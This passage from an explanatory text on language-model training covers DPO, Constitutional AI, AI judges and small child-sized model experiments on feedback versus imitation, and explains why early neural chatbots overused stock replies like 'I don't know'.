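DPO is simpler than a policy gradient because it uses a fixed set of pairs, so the model writes no new replies during training. This also means the model gets no feedback on the mistakes it makes as it changes. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO in tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert judges that reinforcement learning has still continued to win out, though he concedes its advantage is hard to quantify.

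### Who the trainer is in 2025 and 2026

Türkoğlu describes the trainers of InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, as about 40 people, most of them English speakers. They wrote demonstrations and ranked replies. Companies still pay people to do this work. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference judgement costs at least $1 and sometimes more than $10, while a judgement by a capable model costs less than a cent.

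Users also judge replies on Arena, a public website where they compare replies from two anonymous models. Lambert treats Arena as a test of models, but a developer who picks training methods by their Arena results lets those users shape the model indirectly.

The best-known way to replace raters with a program is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 and still uses for Claude. People write a list of principles, called a constitution. In the mimicry part, a model criticizes and rewrites its own replies to fit the principles, then learns to copy the revised versions. In the feedback part, a model picks which of two replies better fits a principle, and these choices replace the raters' comparisons. OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec, and has trained reasoning models to refer to written safety policies. In both cases, people still decide what makes a reply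 good, but they do so once, in general terms, and a program applies their standards to each reply.

Since late 2024, developers have also written rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a single prompt. In Lambert's example, a museum curator asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition, and one criterion is that the reply names exactly five. An AI judge checks each criterion, and the results become the reward. A rubric can reward a reply for fitting its prompt, which stock replies don't do particularly well.

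AI judges can be inconsistent, and they tend to prefer their own replies to those of other models. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but not very biased, while AI judgements are biased but less noisy. Noise largely averages out over thousands of comparisons, but a judge's consistent bias carries over into every model trained on its judgements. Some studies get the best results by sending the hard cases to people and the rest to an AI. Lambert expects human judgements to remain necessary, and reports that companies regard their own collections of them as a major advantage.

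For mathematics and code, the trainer is often an automatic checker that compares an answer with the known solution or runs the program. Training Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, involved about a million demonstrations, a million preference pairs and only 10,000 checkable prompts. Most of the demonstrations came from other models, so programs had partly replaced people in the mimicry stage as well. Developers have since relied much more on checkers. DeepSeek used about 5% as much computing time on reinforcement learning for its R1 model as on pretraining, and Lambert reports that the share has continued to grow at the leading companies. The last stage of R1's training still used reward models for general requests, alongside checkers for reasoning problems.

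Several models from 2026 have another kind of trainer, a stronger or more specialized model that grades every token. This method is called on-policy distillation. The student writes a reply, and the teacher model calculates the probability it would have given each token. The reward for a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gave "Bobby" a probability of 0.90 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, "Bobby" scores −4.5, while a harmless token elsewhere in the reply scores close to zero. The student learns from its own attempts, as it does with a reward, but it learns to imitate the teacher. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each combined the skills of more than ten specialized models in this way.

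Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used a related method for its Composer 2.5 model. A judge model reads the student's attempt, finds a bug and inserts a written hint. The student then learns to match, without the hint, what it would have written with the hint. This resembles how HAL's trainer edited its replies by hand.

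## Does a trainer's feedback add anything that imitation does not give?

Since HAL, researchers have separated the effects of feedback and imitation by training several copies of a small model and giving feedback to only some of them. Feedback usually improved whatever the trainer scored, such as storytelling or being understood. It seldom improved scores on grammar tests, and it barely helped models that had imitated too little text.

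### Reward and imitation with a scripted teacher

Zhang and colleagues built a program that learned to talk about the objects around it from a simulated teacher. The teacher asked a question such as "where is apple", described an object for the learner to repeat, or waited for the learner to describe one. After each reply, the teacher gave a reward and a sentence with the right answer, such as "on the east is cherry", sometimes with "yes" or "no" in front. One version of the learner was trained only on the rewards, one only by imitation, which meant learning to predict the teacher's sentences, and one on both at the same time.

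The tests covered things the teacher had never asked about in training. These were certain pairings of object and place, such as an avocado to the east, and some objects, such as an orange, that the teacher had only described.

| Test questions | Reward only | Imitation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pairings mixed with familiar ones | 0% | 83.7% | 98.9% |
| New pairings only | 0% | 75.1% | 98.3% |
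| Objects never asked about, mixed with familiar ones | 0% | 81.6% | 97.5% |
| Objects never asked about only | 0% | 70.4% | 89.0% |

On new pairings, the learner trained only by imitation got a quarter of the answers wrong, while the learner trained by both imitation and feedback got fewer than one in fifty wrong.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the imitator's difficulty to its point of view. It was copying someone who was talking to it, so it made mistakes when it repeated words such as "yes", "no" and "you" that it should have dropped or changed. The boy who greeted his father with "Hi, Bobby!" made the same mistake. Reward can correct it because the teacher scores what the learner says in its own role. In the combined version, imitation supplied the sentences, and reward trained a small extra network that adjusted the choice of sentence.

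This is good evidence that feedback adds something to hearing a partner talk, but weaker evidence that it adds something to demonstrations, because nobody showed the imitator how a learner should answer. Today's assistants get such demonstrations in supervised fine-tuning, which might have closed much of the gap without any rewards.

### Feedback from people

*Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016), from Facebook's AI laboratory, describes an early attempt to replace the scripted teacher with people. A program read a short story or a list of facts and answered a teacher's questions about it. The teacher responded with a number or, as people more naturally do, in words. The researchers began with a simulated teacher, which let them repeat their experiments exactly. They then hired people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and the method worked with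 them too. In one variant, the program imitated only its own rewarded answers, so the reward determined which answers it imitated.

*Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), which retells these experiments, describes some practical difficulties. Training could become unstable when the program learned from feedback on its latest answers, so the researchers balanced the training data and made the program try a wider range of answers. They also collected people's responses in batches, since updating the program after every response would have been impractical.

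InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2022, applied human feedback to much larger models than before and to open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. Most developers of assistants have since followed its order, training first on demonstrations and then on rankings. Raters preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of a version that had only copied demonstrations. But feedback had trained InstructGPT to please raters, so their preference does not show which abilities had improved.

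Retraining a model of that size repeatedly, leaving out one ingredient each time, is expensive, so much of the controlled evidence comes from "child" models. These are small enough to train dozens of times, and they learn from roughly as much language as a child hears, or less.

### Learning words from trials and demonstrations

*Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (Ma, Wang and Chai, 2024) reports an experiment close to the one HAL's makers did not run. A small student model started with random parameters. In three of every four updates, it learned to predict ordinary text. In the fourth, it received the first five tokens of a sentence and wrote its own continuation, called a trial. An already trained teacher model of the same design continued the same five tokens as a demonstration. Another program scored both continuations, and the student learned from both scores.

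The scores allowed for the student's age. Ma and colleagues had saved more than 100 copies of the teacher at different points in its training and collected over 2.5 million samples of their writing. They used these to train a larger model to estimate, from a piece of text, how many training steps a typical model needs before it writes like that. The reward was:

reward = log(estimated steps / actual steps)

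A student therefore earns a positive reward if it writes at step 500 the way most models write at step 5,000, and a negative reward if it still writes that way at step 50,000.

Ma and colleagues compared four students: one that only predicted text, one whose lessons contained only trials, one whose lessons contained only demonstrations, and one that received both. They trained each student five times on each of two collections of text. To measure how fast a student learned a word, they tracked the word's surprisal, which is the imitation loss on that word. They counted a word as learned once its surprisal had fallen halfway from its highest level to its lowest.

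On one of the collections, the student that only predicted text learned common words after about 870 steps. Trials alone made little difference (about 790 steps). Demonstrations alone reduced this to about 400 steps, and demonstrations with trials reduced it to about 130.

The lessons also gave the student extra text to read, which might have explained the improvement. Ma and colleagues checked this by training another student to imitate the same trials and demonstrations without any scores. It learned at almost the same speed as the student that only predicted ordinary text, so the scores mattered, probably because they let a student compare its attempt with the teacher's. Both attempts began with the same five tokens, and the teacher's usually scored higher, so the student could learn which features of its own writing to abandon.

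The advantage was gone by the end of training, after 10,000 steps, when the students had learned about the same number of words. The student with full lessons averaged 67.5% on language-understanding tasks, and the one without lessons averaged 67.2%. Feedback had helped the student reach about the same level sooner. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the teacher had itself learned only by imitation and had little else to teach.

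Combining imitation with feedback does not always help. *Modeling the Interaction Between Perception-Based and Production-Based Learning in Children's Early Acquisition* (Nikolaus and Fourtassi, 2021) reports that combining the two kinds of learning from the start made a model worse. Ma and colleagues contrast this result with their own and suspect that the reward caused the difference. It measured how many words the model's sentence shared with a reference sentence, which is a cruder signal than a teacher's correction.

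### Better stories

In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) tested whether feedback could improve a small model's stories. They first trained the model to predict text from the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on amounts of text closer to what a child encounters. They saved copies of the model at six points during this training, between 20 million and 900 million words, counting repeats.

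Each copy then generated 331,200 stories, all starting from the same line about a long, magical tale in a faraway land. A larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored each story from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity. The reward combined these scores with a bonus for length and a KL penalty.

Feedback greatly improved the copy that had read 90 million words. Its stories then scored higher than those of the 500-million-word copy before feedback. Mayer Martins and colleagues conclude that 1 million words of interaction improved storytelling as much as 410 million more words of text.

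How much text feedback saves depends on what one counts. A million words is only about three per story, so the total apparently covers the teacher's three marks but not the stories themselves, which came to about 20 million words. Learning from feedback also took each copy 20 hours on a graphics processor, whereas reading 900 million words had taken less than 10. The saving in text still matters if the aim is to understand how children learn from so few words.

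Coherence and creativity improved more than readability. Feedback hardly changed how varied the model's word choices were, so the model did not earn its higher marks by narrowing them. Its grammar stayed about the same. The clearest gain outside storytelling was on a test of entity tracking, in which a model reads about a series of changes and predicts how things end up. The 900-million-word copy's score rose from 30.3% to 33.1%, which fits with the need to track characters and objects in a story.

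### Being understood

In *Wanting to be Understood*, Xu, Ralston and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for being easy to understand. They first trained this model, which played the child, to predict about 725,000 words that parents had said to babies of up to 12 months, taken from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations between children and adults. Google's Gemini then played the parent in about 200 scenes, such as a morning spent exploring a box of fabric squares and plastic spoons. After each turn, Gemini rated from 0 to 100 how easy the child's last utterance was to understand. To avoid inflated scores, Xu and colleagues gave Gemini separate instructions for the ratings, telling it to act as a teacher.

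The ratings rose by about 0.003 points per round, or about 12 points over 4,000 rounds. The child's utterances also became more like those of real children. Xu and colleagues suggest that a speaker who knows little can be understood best by speaking simply.

Learning to be understood changed how the child model used language, but its knowledge of grammar and meaning showed no consistent change. In one test with made-up words, a model that has learned the plural rule should rate "two wugs" as more likely than "two wug" after "this is a wug". The child model got 5 of 11 such items right before the conversations and 4 afterwards. In another test, it had to pick the odd one out of three words, such as "mommy", "banana" and "baby". Its score rose from 51% to 52%, a difference of one correct answer.

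### Which responses from a caregiver help with grammar?

Parents usually respond to a child's sentences by saying "okay", asking "what?", smiling, or carrying on with the topic, and rarely give a numerical score. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) tested these responses one at a time in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, which nobody could do with a real child.

For each kind of response, the researchers trained a reward model on CHILDES conversations to predict from a child's utterance how the caregiver would respond. They then took a small language model trained on 1 million or 10 million words of caregivers' speech and trained it further to produce utterances that would get that response or, for clarification requests, avoid it. Finally, they used a program to check whether the model's sentences were grammatical. The table shows the change in the proportion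 of grammatical sentences, in percentage points.

| Rewarded for | After 1 million words | After 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver reuses the child's sentence structure | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Caregiver does not ask for clarification | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Caregiver acknowledges the utterance ("okay") | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Caregiver responds warmly | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Caregiver stays close to the child's meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

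All of these effects were statistically significant except those of acknowledgement.

An adult reuses a child's structure by, for example, answering "I eat" with "Mommy eats too". Adults do this more readily when the child's sentence was well formed, so the reuse is a sign of good grammar even if the adult doesn't intend to teach. A reply that stays close to the child's meaning may instead be a sign of a grammatical error, because adults often repeat a faulty sentence in its correct form.

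Warmth made the model's utterances longer, which gave it more chances to make mistakes, as in "now i will have to clean this with your room won't you?" A trainer's pleasure can therefore be a poor guide to an utterance's quality, at least for grammar.

The improvements did not carry over to minimal-pair tests, where none of the caregiver rewards reliably raised scores. These tests check whether the model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair that differs in one detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". One reason may be that the tests include many constructions that a child model would seldom attempt and so seldom get feedback on. A model could also make fewer mistakes by keeping to sentences it already handles well.

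Another reward suggests that such narrowing can happen. To find out how much improvement was possible, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model directly on sentences from the minimal-pair tests. Using this reward raised the language model's scores on those tests and the proportion of its own sentences that were grammatical. It also produced the least varied vocabulary of all the rewards, with sentences such as "there is a horse", "that is a girl" and "that is a chair". Liu and colleagues expect some loss of variety when a model gives up ungrammatical constructions. They point out that the loss here accompanied real learning, but these sentences would also suit a great many situations.

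### A largely negative result

Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, found less benefit from feedback. Their model learned both roles from 10 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. They then tried to improve its replies as the child, using PPO with four rewards. The first counted the words a reply shared with an answer written by Llama, the second compared the meanings of those two answers, the third used a language model's score for the reply, and the fourth depended on the probability Llama assigned to the reply.

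The main test paired a caregiver's line with a real child's answer and with an unrelated utterance, and checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. The model chose correctly 64.3% of the time before feedback. After PPO, it scored lower, between 60.6% and 63.7% depending on the reward. Training was often unstable, and when the reward came from the language model's scores, it began to fall after about 3,000 steps.

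DPO worked better. Padovani and colleagues trained the model on 18,000 pairs, each containing a child's real answer and a randomly chosen one, and its score rose to 68.4%. However, the test used the same kind of pairs, and preferring the real answer over a random one is close to imitation. The results don't include a model trained only to imitate the same 18,000 real answers, so it is unclear whether the contrast with random answers contributed to the gain.

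None of the methods helped with grammar. On a standard set of minimal pairs, the model scored 56.1% before feedback and between 55.1% and 56.4% after it. Entity tracking again improved under three of the four PPO rewards, from 30.7% to between 34.1% and 36.0%, but the reward for shared words cut it to 16.2%. Mayer Martins and colleagues' explanation fits less well here, because the model had practised short replies, not stories.

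Padovani and colleagues call their work a pilot study and did not search for the best training settings, so PPO may have failed because of the settings as much as the rewards. But their grammar result agrees with those of Xu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, who used different models and rewards. The exception was the reward model that Liu and colleagues trained on the grammar tests themselves. Feedback can apparently teach grammar if the reward is about grammar, but a reward for clarity, warmth or relevance does not.

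### How much imitation has to come first?

In the storytelling experiment, the copy trained on only 20 million words barely improved with feedback. Its stories scored close to zero both before and after, though they became longer because length was the one part of the reward that the copy could raise. The copy trained on 50 million words did improve, so Mayer Martins and colleagues place the threshold for this task between 20 and 50 million words.

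That number does not apply to every task. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 70 million tokens of web text, then alternated between more of that training and a communication game. The model summarized a passage, a listener program answered a question using only the summary, and the model received a reward if the answer was good. In four runs, the reward never rose, and the summaries soon turned into nonsense.

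Stöpler and colleagues then started from T5, a model already trained on far more text. Its reward rose, partly because it wrote longer summaries that kept more of the passage. When they penalized length, it dropped small words such as "the" and "of". Its grammar did not improve with or without the penalty.

Extended conversation seems hard for small models too. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a large model rewrite a small one's replies, then trained the small one to prefer the rewritten versions. When the small model had first been trained on 100 million words, this feedback made its replies more grammatical and coherent. In preliminary experiments, models first trained on less text tended to repeat themselves or lose track of the conversation, and feedback gave inconsistent results.

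| Study | Imitation before feedback | What the trainer scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | None, but three imitation updates for each lesson | Continuing a sentence | Faster word learning |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.1 million words | Utterances likely to draw a given response | Erratic |
| Liu and colleagues | 1 million words | The same | Consistent effects |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.7 million words | Being understood | Improvement |
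| Mayer Martins and colleagues | 20 million words | Stories | Almost no improvement |
| Mayer Martins and colleagues | 50 million words | Stories | Improvement |
| Stöpler and colleagues | 70 million tokens | Summaries that help a listener | No improvement |
| Salhan and colleagues | Under 100 million words | Replies in a long conversation | Inconsistent |

The amount of imitation needed seems to depend on how soon the model can earn a reward. A model that has read less than a million words sometimes produces a clear one-word request, which Gemini could rate highly. A model trained on 70 million tokens may still almost never write a summary that lets a listener answer a question. Harder tasks therefore require more imitation before there are any successes to reward.

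Imitation can also happen alongside the trainer's feedback instead of in a separate, earlier stage. Zhang and colleagues trained with both signals at once, and Ma and colleagues alternated between them from the beginning. But when Ma and colleagues used as many reward updates as imitation updates, training became unstable and the student ended up worse.

At the other extreme, a model can learn so much by imitation that feedback has less to add. The storytelling model trained on 900 million words gained less from feedback than those trained on 90 million or 200 million, although its stories still scored highest. This need not hold for every skill, since reward greatly improved DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mathematics even after full-scale pretraining.

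### How well do programs stand in for people?

Nearly all the teachers in these experiments were programs, and several of them both trained the model and judged the outcome. Llama scored stories from a model trained on Llama's own scores, and Gemini did the same with ratings of clarity. A model can raise such scores by learning what its judge tends to reward. Xu and colleagues checked Gemini by asking GPT-4 to rate 125 of the child's utterances, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.57. This suggests that Gemini's ratings measured something real, but also that another judge would have rewarded many utterances differently. Neither study had people rate the final output.

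Simulated teachers can also be too strict. The one that Zhang and colleagues used would have punished a correct answer in different words.

Liu and colleagues' rewards are more realistic because they come from what caregivers said. *Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors*, a large study of transcribed conversations, found that caregivers acknowledge an utterance more often when it is grammatical, and Liu and colleagues' model learned from the same sort of evidence. But programs labelled the caregivers' responses, and the transcripts leave out tone of voice, gaze and gesture. A child gets more information than the model did but has more to interpret, since a puzzled look might be about pronunciation or word choice rather than grammar.

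Padovani and colleagues made the most direct comparison between real and simulated speech. They repeated their DPO training with answers that Llama had written in the role of a child. The model's score rose only from 64.3% to 64.9%, whereas training with real children's answers had raised it to 68.4%. The model easily learned to tell Llama's answers from random ones, but this hardly helped it recognize what a child would say.

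Programs can also give far more feedback than a person can. For each copy of the storyteller, Llama marked about a hundred stories for every reward or punishment that Cobot received from its users. At Lambert's estimate of at least $1 for a human judgement, paying people to mark those stories would have cost more than $330,000 per copy. One person reading a story a minute, eight hours a day, would have needed almost two years to mark the stories for one copy.

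## Why does an imitating model fall back on stock replies?

Between about 2015 and 2020, researchers trained conversational programs on tens of millions of film lines, tweets and emails, far more text than the child-sized models had. Most of what these programs wrote was grammatical, but a great many of their replies were "I don't know". No trainer had scored the replies, so a trainer's approval cannot have made them generic.

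The problem no longer occurs in this extreme form, but it is still the clearest case of stock replies from imitation alone. Researchers who studied it closely distinguished three causes: stock replies are common in the training text, the software picked the most likely reply, and the models made poor use of the prompt.

### Chatbots that didn't know

Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, trained a network to predict each line of a film's subtitles from the line before. The subtitles don't mark who is speaking, so Vinyals and Le treated every line as a reply to the previous one. The model learned that a cat has four legs and that the sky is blue, and it could repeat a name the user had just given. But it replied "i don't know" when asked about the purpose of emotions, and "nothing" when asked what it liked to talk about.

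Four judges compared the answers that Vinyals and Le's model gave to 200 questions with those of CleverBot, a popular older chatbot. At least three of the judges preferred the new model on 97 questions and CleverBot on 60. Vinyals and Le still admitted that their model's answers were short and sometimes unsatisfying. They thought the training objective was wrong, because people talk to exchange information and predicting the next line doesn't capture that.

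Older chatbots had stock replies too, but programmers wrote those, whereas nobody wrote "I don't know" into the neural chatbots. *Teaching Machines to Converse* explains that ELIZA looked for a keyword in the user's line and, if it found none, gave a generic reply or repeated an earlier sentence.

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, measured the problem in a similar model, also trained on subtitles. Four phrases made up 32% of its replies: "I don't know", "I don't know what you are talking about", "Oh my god", and one calling something a bad idea.

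The model had better replies available. For "How old are you?", its list of candidates began with "I don't know" and "I'm fine", but "Twenty-five" appeared further down. A version trained on Twitter handled simple messages reasonably well, answering "How are you doing?" with "I'm good, thanks". But when someone wrote that they were waiting with biscuits, it replied that it had no idea what they were talking about.

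Google's Smart Reply, launched in November 2015, suggests three short replies to an email. An early prototype had the same trouble and suggested "I love you" in response to seemingly anything, according to Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015).

*Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) lists the model's ten most likely replies to "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" Nine accepted, mostly in variations of "I'll be there", and the tenth was "What time?" Google therefore grouped replies by meaning and showed only one from each group. If the suggestions included a yes but no refusal, the software replaced the third suggestion with the most likely refusal. Without these steps, users clicked on suggestions about 7.5% less often.

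### Stock replies are common in the data

People often give stock replies. Li and colleagues found "I don't know" in 0.45% of the subtitle sentences, which they considered a high rate for such varied text.

Email is even more repetitive. Kannan and colleagues ranked a list of possible replies by how common they were, ignoring the incoming message. The reply the person had actually sent was in the top ten for 32% of messages. Smart Reply's model, which did use the incoming message, reached 48%, so ranking by frequency alone did two-thirds as well by this measure.

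Frequency alone cannot explain the chatbots' behaviour, though. A model that reproduced the rate in the subtitles would write "I don't know" in about one reply out of 220. Li and colleagues' model gave one of its four most common replies almost a third of the time, so something else had made it overuse common phrases.

### Picking the likeliest reply

Suppose 100 people answer the same question. Twenty say "I don't know", and the other 80 each give a different answer. A perfect imitator learns to assign a probability of 20% to "I don't know" and 1% to each of the other answers. If the software then picks the likeliest reply, it says "I don't know" every time, even though 80 of the 100 people gave a better answer. The model's probabilities are correct in this example, so the dullness comes entirely from how the software uses them.

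Specific answers rank low because there are so many of them that each one is rare. In a sample of 10 million short email replies, Kannan and colleagues found that more than 40% appeared only once. They suspected that refusals also vary widely, because people may prefer to word them less directly than "I can't make it". If so, each wording would be rare and would rank below a plain "Yes, I'll be there".

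A comparison by Li and colleagues fits this explanation. They normally looked for the most likely reply with a beam search, which in their case extended 200 promising partial replies at once. A greedy search is less thorough. It takes only the most likely next word each time, so it often misses the most likely whole reply. On Twitter conversations, the same model gave more varied replies with the greedy search, with 14.8 different word pairs per 100 words compared with 10.7 for the beam search.

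The designers had borrowed the networks and the search from machine translation, where picking the most likely output works well. In *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018) illustrate how conversation differs with the sentence "I would add Metropolis to the list." They give two French translations, which share most of their words. But one person might reply to the sentence by praising the film, another might praise its director, and another might ask whether it came from a book. Picking the most likely output therefore loses little in translation, but in conversation it loses nearly everything that people might have said.

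### Making poor use of the prompt

The example of the 100 people assumed a perfect imitator, and the chatbots of 2015 were far from perfect. Suppose a model cannot tell ten questions apart. Each question has its own best answer, which people give 30% of the time, and people say "I don't know" to each question 5% of the time. The model averages over all ten, so it gives each best answer a probability of only 3%, while "I don't know" stays at 5%. "I don't know" is now the model's most likely reply to all ten questions, even though people give the best answer to each question more often.

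This is close to Google Research's explanation of "I love you". The phrase was very common in email, as were "Thanks" and "Sounds good", so it was a safe choice when the model's confidence was low. The same tendency may also explain why Li and colleagues' model did better with simple messages, which were probably easier for it to recognize.

Wu and colleagues tried to explain mathematically why training might leave a model so insensitive to the prompt. They split the probability of a reply into two parts:

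log p(reply | prompt) = log p(words | prompt) + log p(order | words, prompt)

The first part is the probability of choosing a particular set of words, and the second is the probability of putting them in a particular order. If a prompt has many good replies, the words they share get most of the probability. In the replies about *Metropolis*, those are words like "I" and "film" rather than "director" or "background". Wu and colleagues argue that the prompt has almost no influence on the second part when the training text is full of replies that suit any prompt, so the model mainly learns to arrange the chosen words grammatically. It therefore tends to choose common words and put them in a common order.

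Their derivation needs some strong simplifications, such as treating each word choice as independent of the others. Experiments also provide evidence that the models neglected the conversation. *Learning from Perturbations* (Zhou, Li and Li, 2021) describes earlier tests in which researchers shuffled, reversed or deleted parts of the conversation before a model predicted the next line. The changes generally made little difference to the predictions.

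### Scoring replies by mutual information

Li and colleagues proposed a remedy that penalizes replies for being common everywhere:

score = log p(reply | prompt) − k × log p(reply)

The last term contains the reply's overall probability, which a language model estimates without using the prompt. The number k sets the size of the penalty. At k = 0, the software picks the most likely reply, as before. At k = 1, the score is the logarithm of how many times more probable the prompt makes the reply. The average of this logarithm over all prompts and replies is called mutual information, and it measures how much knowing one helps to predict the other.

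| Reply | Probability given the prompt | Overall probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Specific | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Garbled | 0.0000001 | 0.0000000001 | 1,000 |

In this invented example, the stock reply is 20 times as likely as the specific one given the prompt. But the prompt only doubles the stock reply's probability, while it multiplies the specific reply's by 100, so the specific reply scores higher for any k above about 0.43.

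A large penalty can favor garbled replies. The garbled reply here is extremely unlikely in this context, but at k = 1 it ranks first because it is even less likely elsewhere. At k = 0.5 it would rank last. Li and colleagues got ungrammatical replies because the penalty applies to fluent language as well as stock phrases. They reduced the problem by penalizing only the first few words of each reply, since the opening largely determines the rest of a sentence and the ungrammatical parts tended to come later.

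They also tried a version that works backwards. By Bayes' theorem, the same score can be rearranged, apart from a term that is equal for all replies to one prompt:

score = (1 − k) × log p(reply | prompt) + k × log p(prompt | reply)

A second model, trained with prompts and replies swapped, estimates how likely the prompt is given the reply. "Twenty-five" makes a question about age fairly easy to guess, while "I don't know" could follow almost any question. The backward model can only judge a finished reply, so the software first generates candidates with the ordinary model and then reranks them. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) notes two drawbacks, the time it takes to train another model and the need for a varied list of candidates.

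### What mutual information achieved

On the subtitles, the version with the direct penalty more than tripled the variety of words in the replies. The ordinary model answered "How come you never say it?" with "I don't know", while this version answered "Because I don't want to hurt you". To "How much time do you have here?", it replied "Not long enough. Sorry, sir." Some replies made less sense. For "How old are you?", it suggested "Long" as well as "Twenty-eight".

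On Twitter, the backward version raised the number of different word pairs from 10.7 to 27.0 per 100 words. Its replies also shared more phrases with replies people had written. Judges slightly preferred them to the ordinary model's replies, and Li and colleagues had told the judges to favour specific replies. An older program that adapted translation software had even more varied wording, with 35.1 different pairs per 100 words, but the judges liked it less, so varied wording is a poor substitute for human judgements of quality.

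Google used the same principle in Smart Reply, dividing a reply's probability by a measure of how common the reply was overall. "Yes!" then fell out of the top ten replies to the meeting invitation, and the system suggested "I love you" less often.

Later researchers found the backward version less impressive. Zhou and colleagues noticed that a reply can make the prompt easy to guess by repeating it. When asked what someone had done with a man in a bar last night, an ordinary model replied "Nothing at all." The backward version selected a full sentence that repeated the bar, the man and the night but was no more informative. On a set of everyday dialogues, it doubled the overlap between replies and the user's last line. People who chatted with the programs rated the ordinary model's diversity 3.05 out of 5 and the backward version's 3.02.

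Baheti, Ritter and colleagues (2018), in *Generating More Interesting Responses in Neural Conversation Models with Distributional Constraints*, also tested the backward version, using film dialogue. Punctuation and very common words such as "the" and "you" made up about 85% of its output, compared with 71% of the films' own replies. Raters agreed that its replies added something new to the conversation 43% of the time, compared with 64% for the films' replies.

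Reranking has limited success partly because it cannot add new replies to the list of candidates. Gao, Galley and Li (2018) explain in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* that the ordinary model still chooses the candidates by their likelihood, so most are bland before reranking starts.

Wu and colleagues concluded that the fundamental fault lay in how the model learns rather than in how it searches for a reply. They compared models on conversations from a Chinese social network. Three people labelled the replies and judged 27.0% of the ordinary model's to be informative. Using mutual information raised this only to 28.2%. The researchers then added a training penalty that applied whenever a randomly chosen reply scored almost as high as the real one, which raised the figure to 36.4%.

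The improvement suggests that the model had not learned to use the prompt well. But the comparison does not test the search fairly, because mutual information only reordered candidates that a search for likely replies had already found. Wu and colleagues did not try picking replies at random according to their probabilities, which would have tested the search more directly.

### A test from the philosophy of conversation

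Most of these studies measured variety or asked people for their opinions. *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* (Khayrallah and Sedoc, 2020) looked at the model's probabilities instead. Its test takes its name from the philosopher H. P. Grice, who proposed in 1975 that people in conversation follow certain maxims, including the maxim of quantity, which is to be informative. A speaker who knows what colour grass is but answers "I don't know" when asked violates this maxim, while one who answers "Grass is purple" violates the maxim of being truthful.

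For each prompt in the training data, the test compares the probability the model assigns to "I don't know" with the probability it assigns to the reply that actually followed, adjusting for length. Khayrallah and Sedoc expected a good model to score the real reply higher because it had seen that reply during training.

The researchers trained models on about 80,000 turns of dialogue written for learners of English, and on a filtered version that left out replies that go with many different prompts. For each version, they compared standard training settings with the best ones they could find. The settings included vocabulary size and several measures against overfitting. The table shows how often "I don't know" beat the real reply.

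| Training data | Standard settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| All dialogues | 71.5% | 4.7% |
| Filtered dialogues | 62.1% | 10.8% |

Removing generic replies from the data helped only a little, while better settings nearly eliminated the problem by this measure. Poor training seems to have mattered more here than how often stock replies appeared in the data, although the filter may have missed some of them.

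The low figure of 4.7% may partly measure memory, because even a perfect imitator can fail the test. In the example of the 100 people, a perfect imitator gives "I don't know" a probability of 20% and every other reply 1%. Those probabilities are exactly right, but it would fail the test on all 80 informative answers. To pass, a model has to remember which reply followed each prompt.

Human ratings are consistent with this. Among models trained on all the dialogues, better settings raised the average rating for interest only from 2.6 to 2.7 out of 5, while real replies scored 4.0. Coherence improved more, from 3.5 to 3.8. The model trained on filtered dialogues with the best settings was the most interesting of the four, at 3.3, but also the least coherent, at 3.1.

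### What larger models and random sampling changed

Poor use of the prompt has largely disappeared as a cause of stock replies, because larger models trained on much more text use the prompt far better. The change showed in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest for conversational chatbots. Paranjape, See and colleagues (2020) note in *Neural Generation Meets Real People* that none of the top three entries in the previous contest had used a neural network to write replies. Their own entry relied heavily on GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. In their sample conversation, a user plans to spend the day with friends, and the program says that it loves spending time with friends and asks what they will do together. The reply is unsurprising, but it fits what the user said and wouldn't suit a question about someone's age.

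Today's assistants also usually choose each word at random according to its probability, instead of always picking the likeliest reply. This way, the perfect imitator in the example says "I don't know" 20% of the time, as people do. Li and colleagues considered random sampling in 2015 but rejected it because they wanted to find a proper objective rather than add noise to an inadequate one.

Sampling alone would not have fixed the chatbots of 2015, because random sampling works well only if the model already uses the prompt well. With sampling, the model that confused ten questions would produce "I don't know" only 5% of the time, which is the human rate, but 27% of the time it would produce the best answer to one of the other nine questions.

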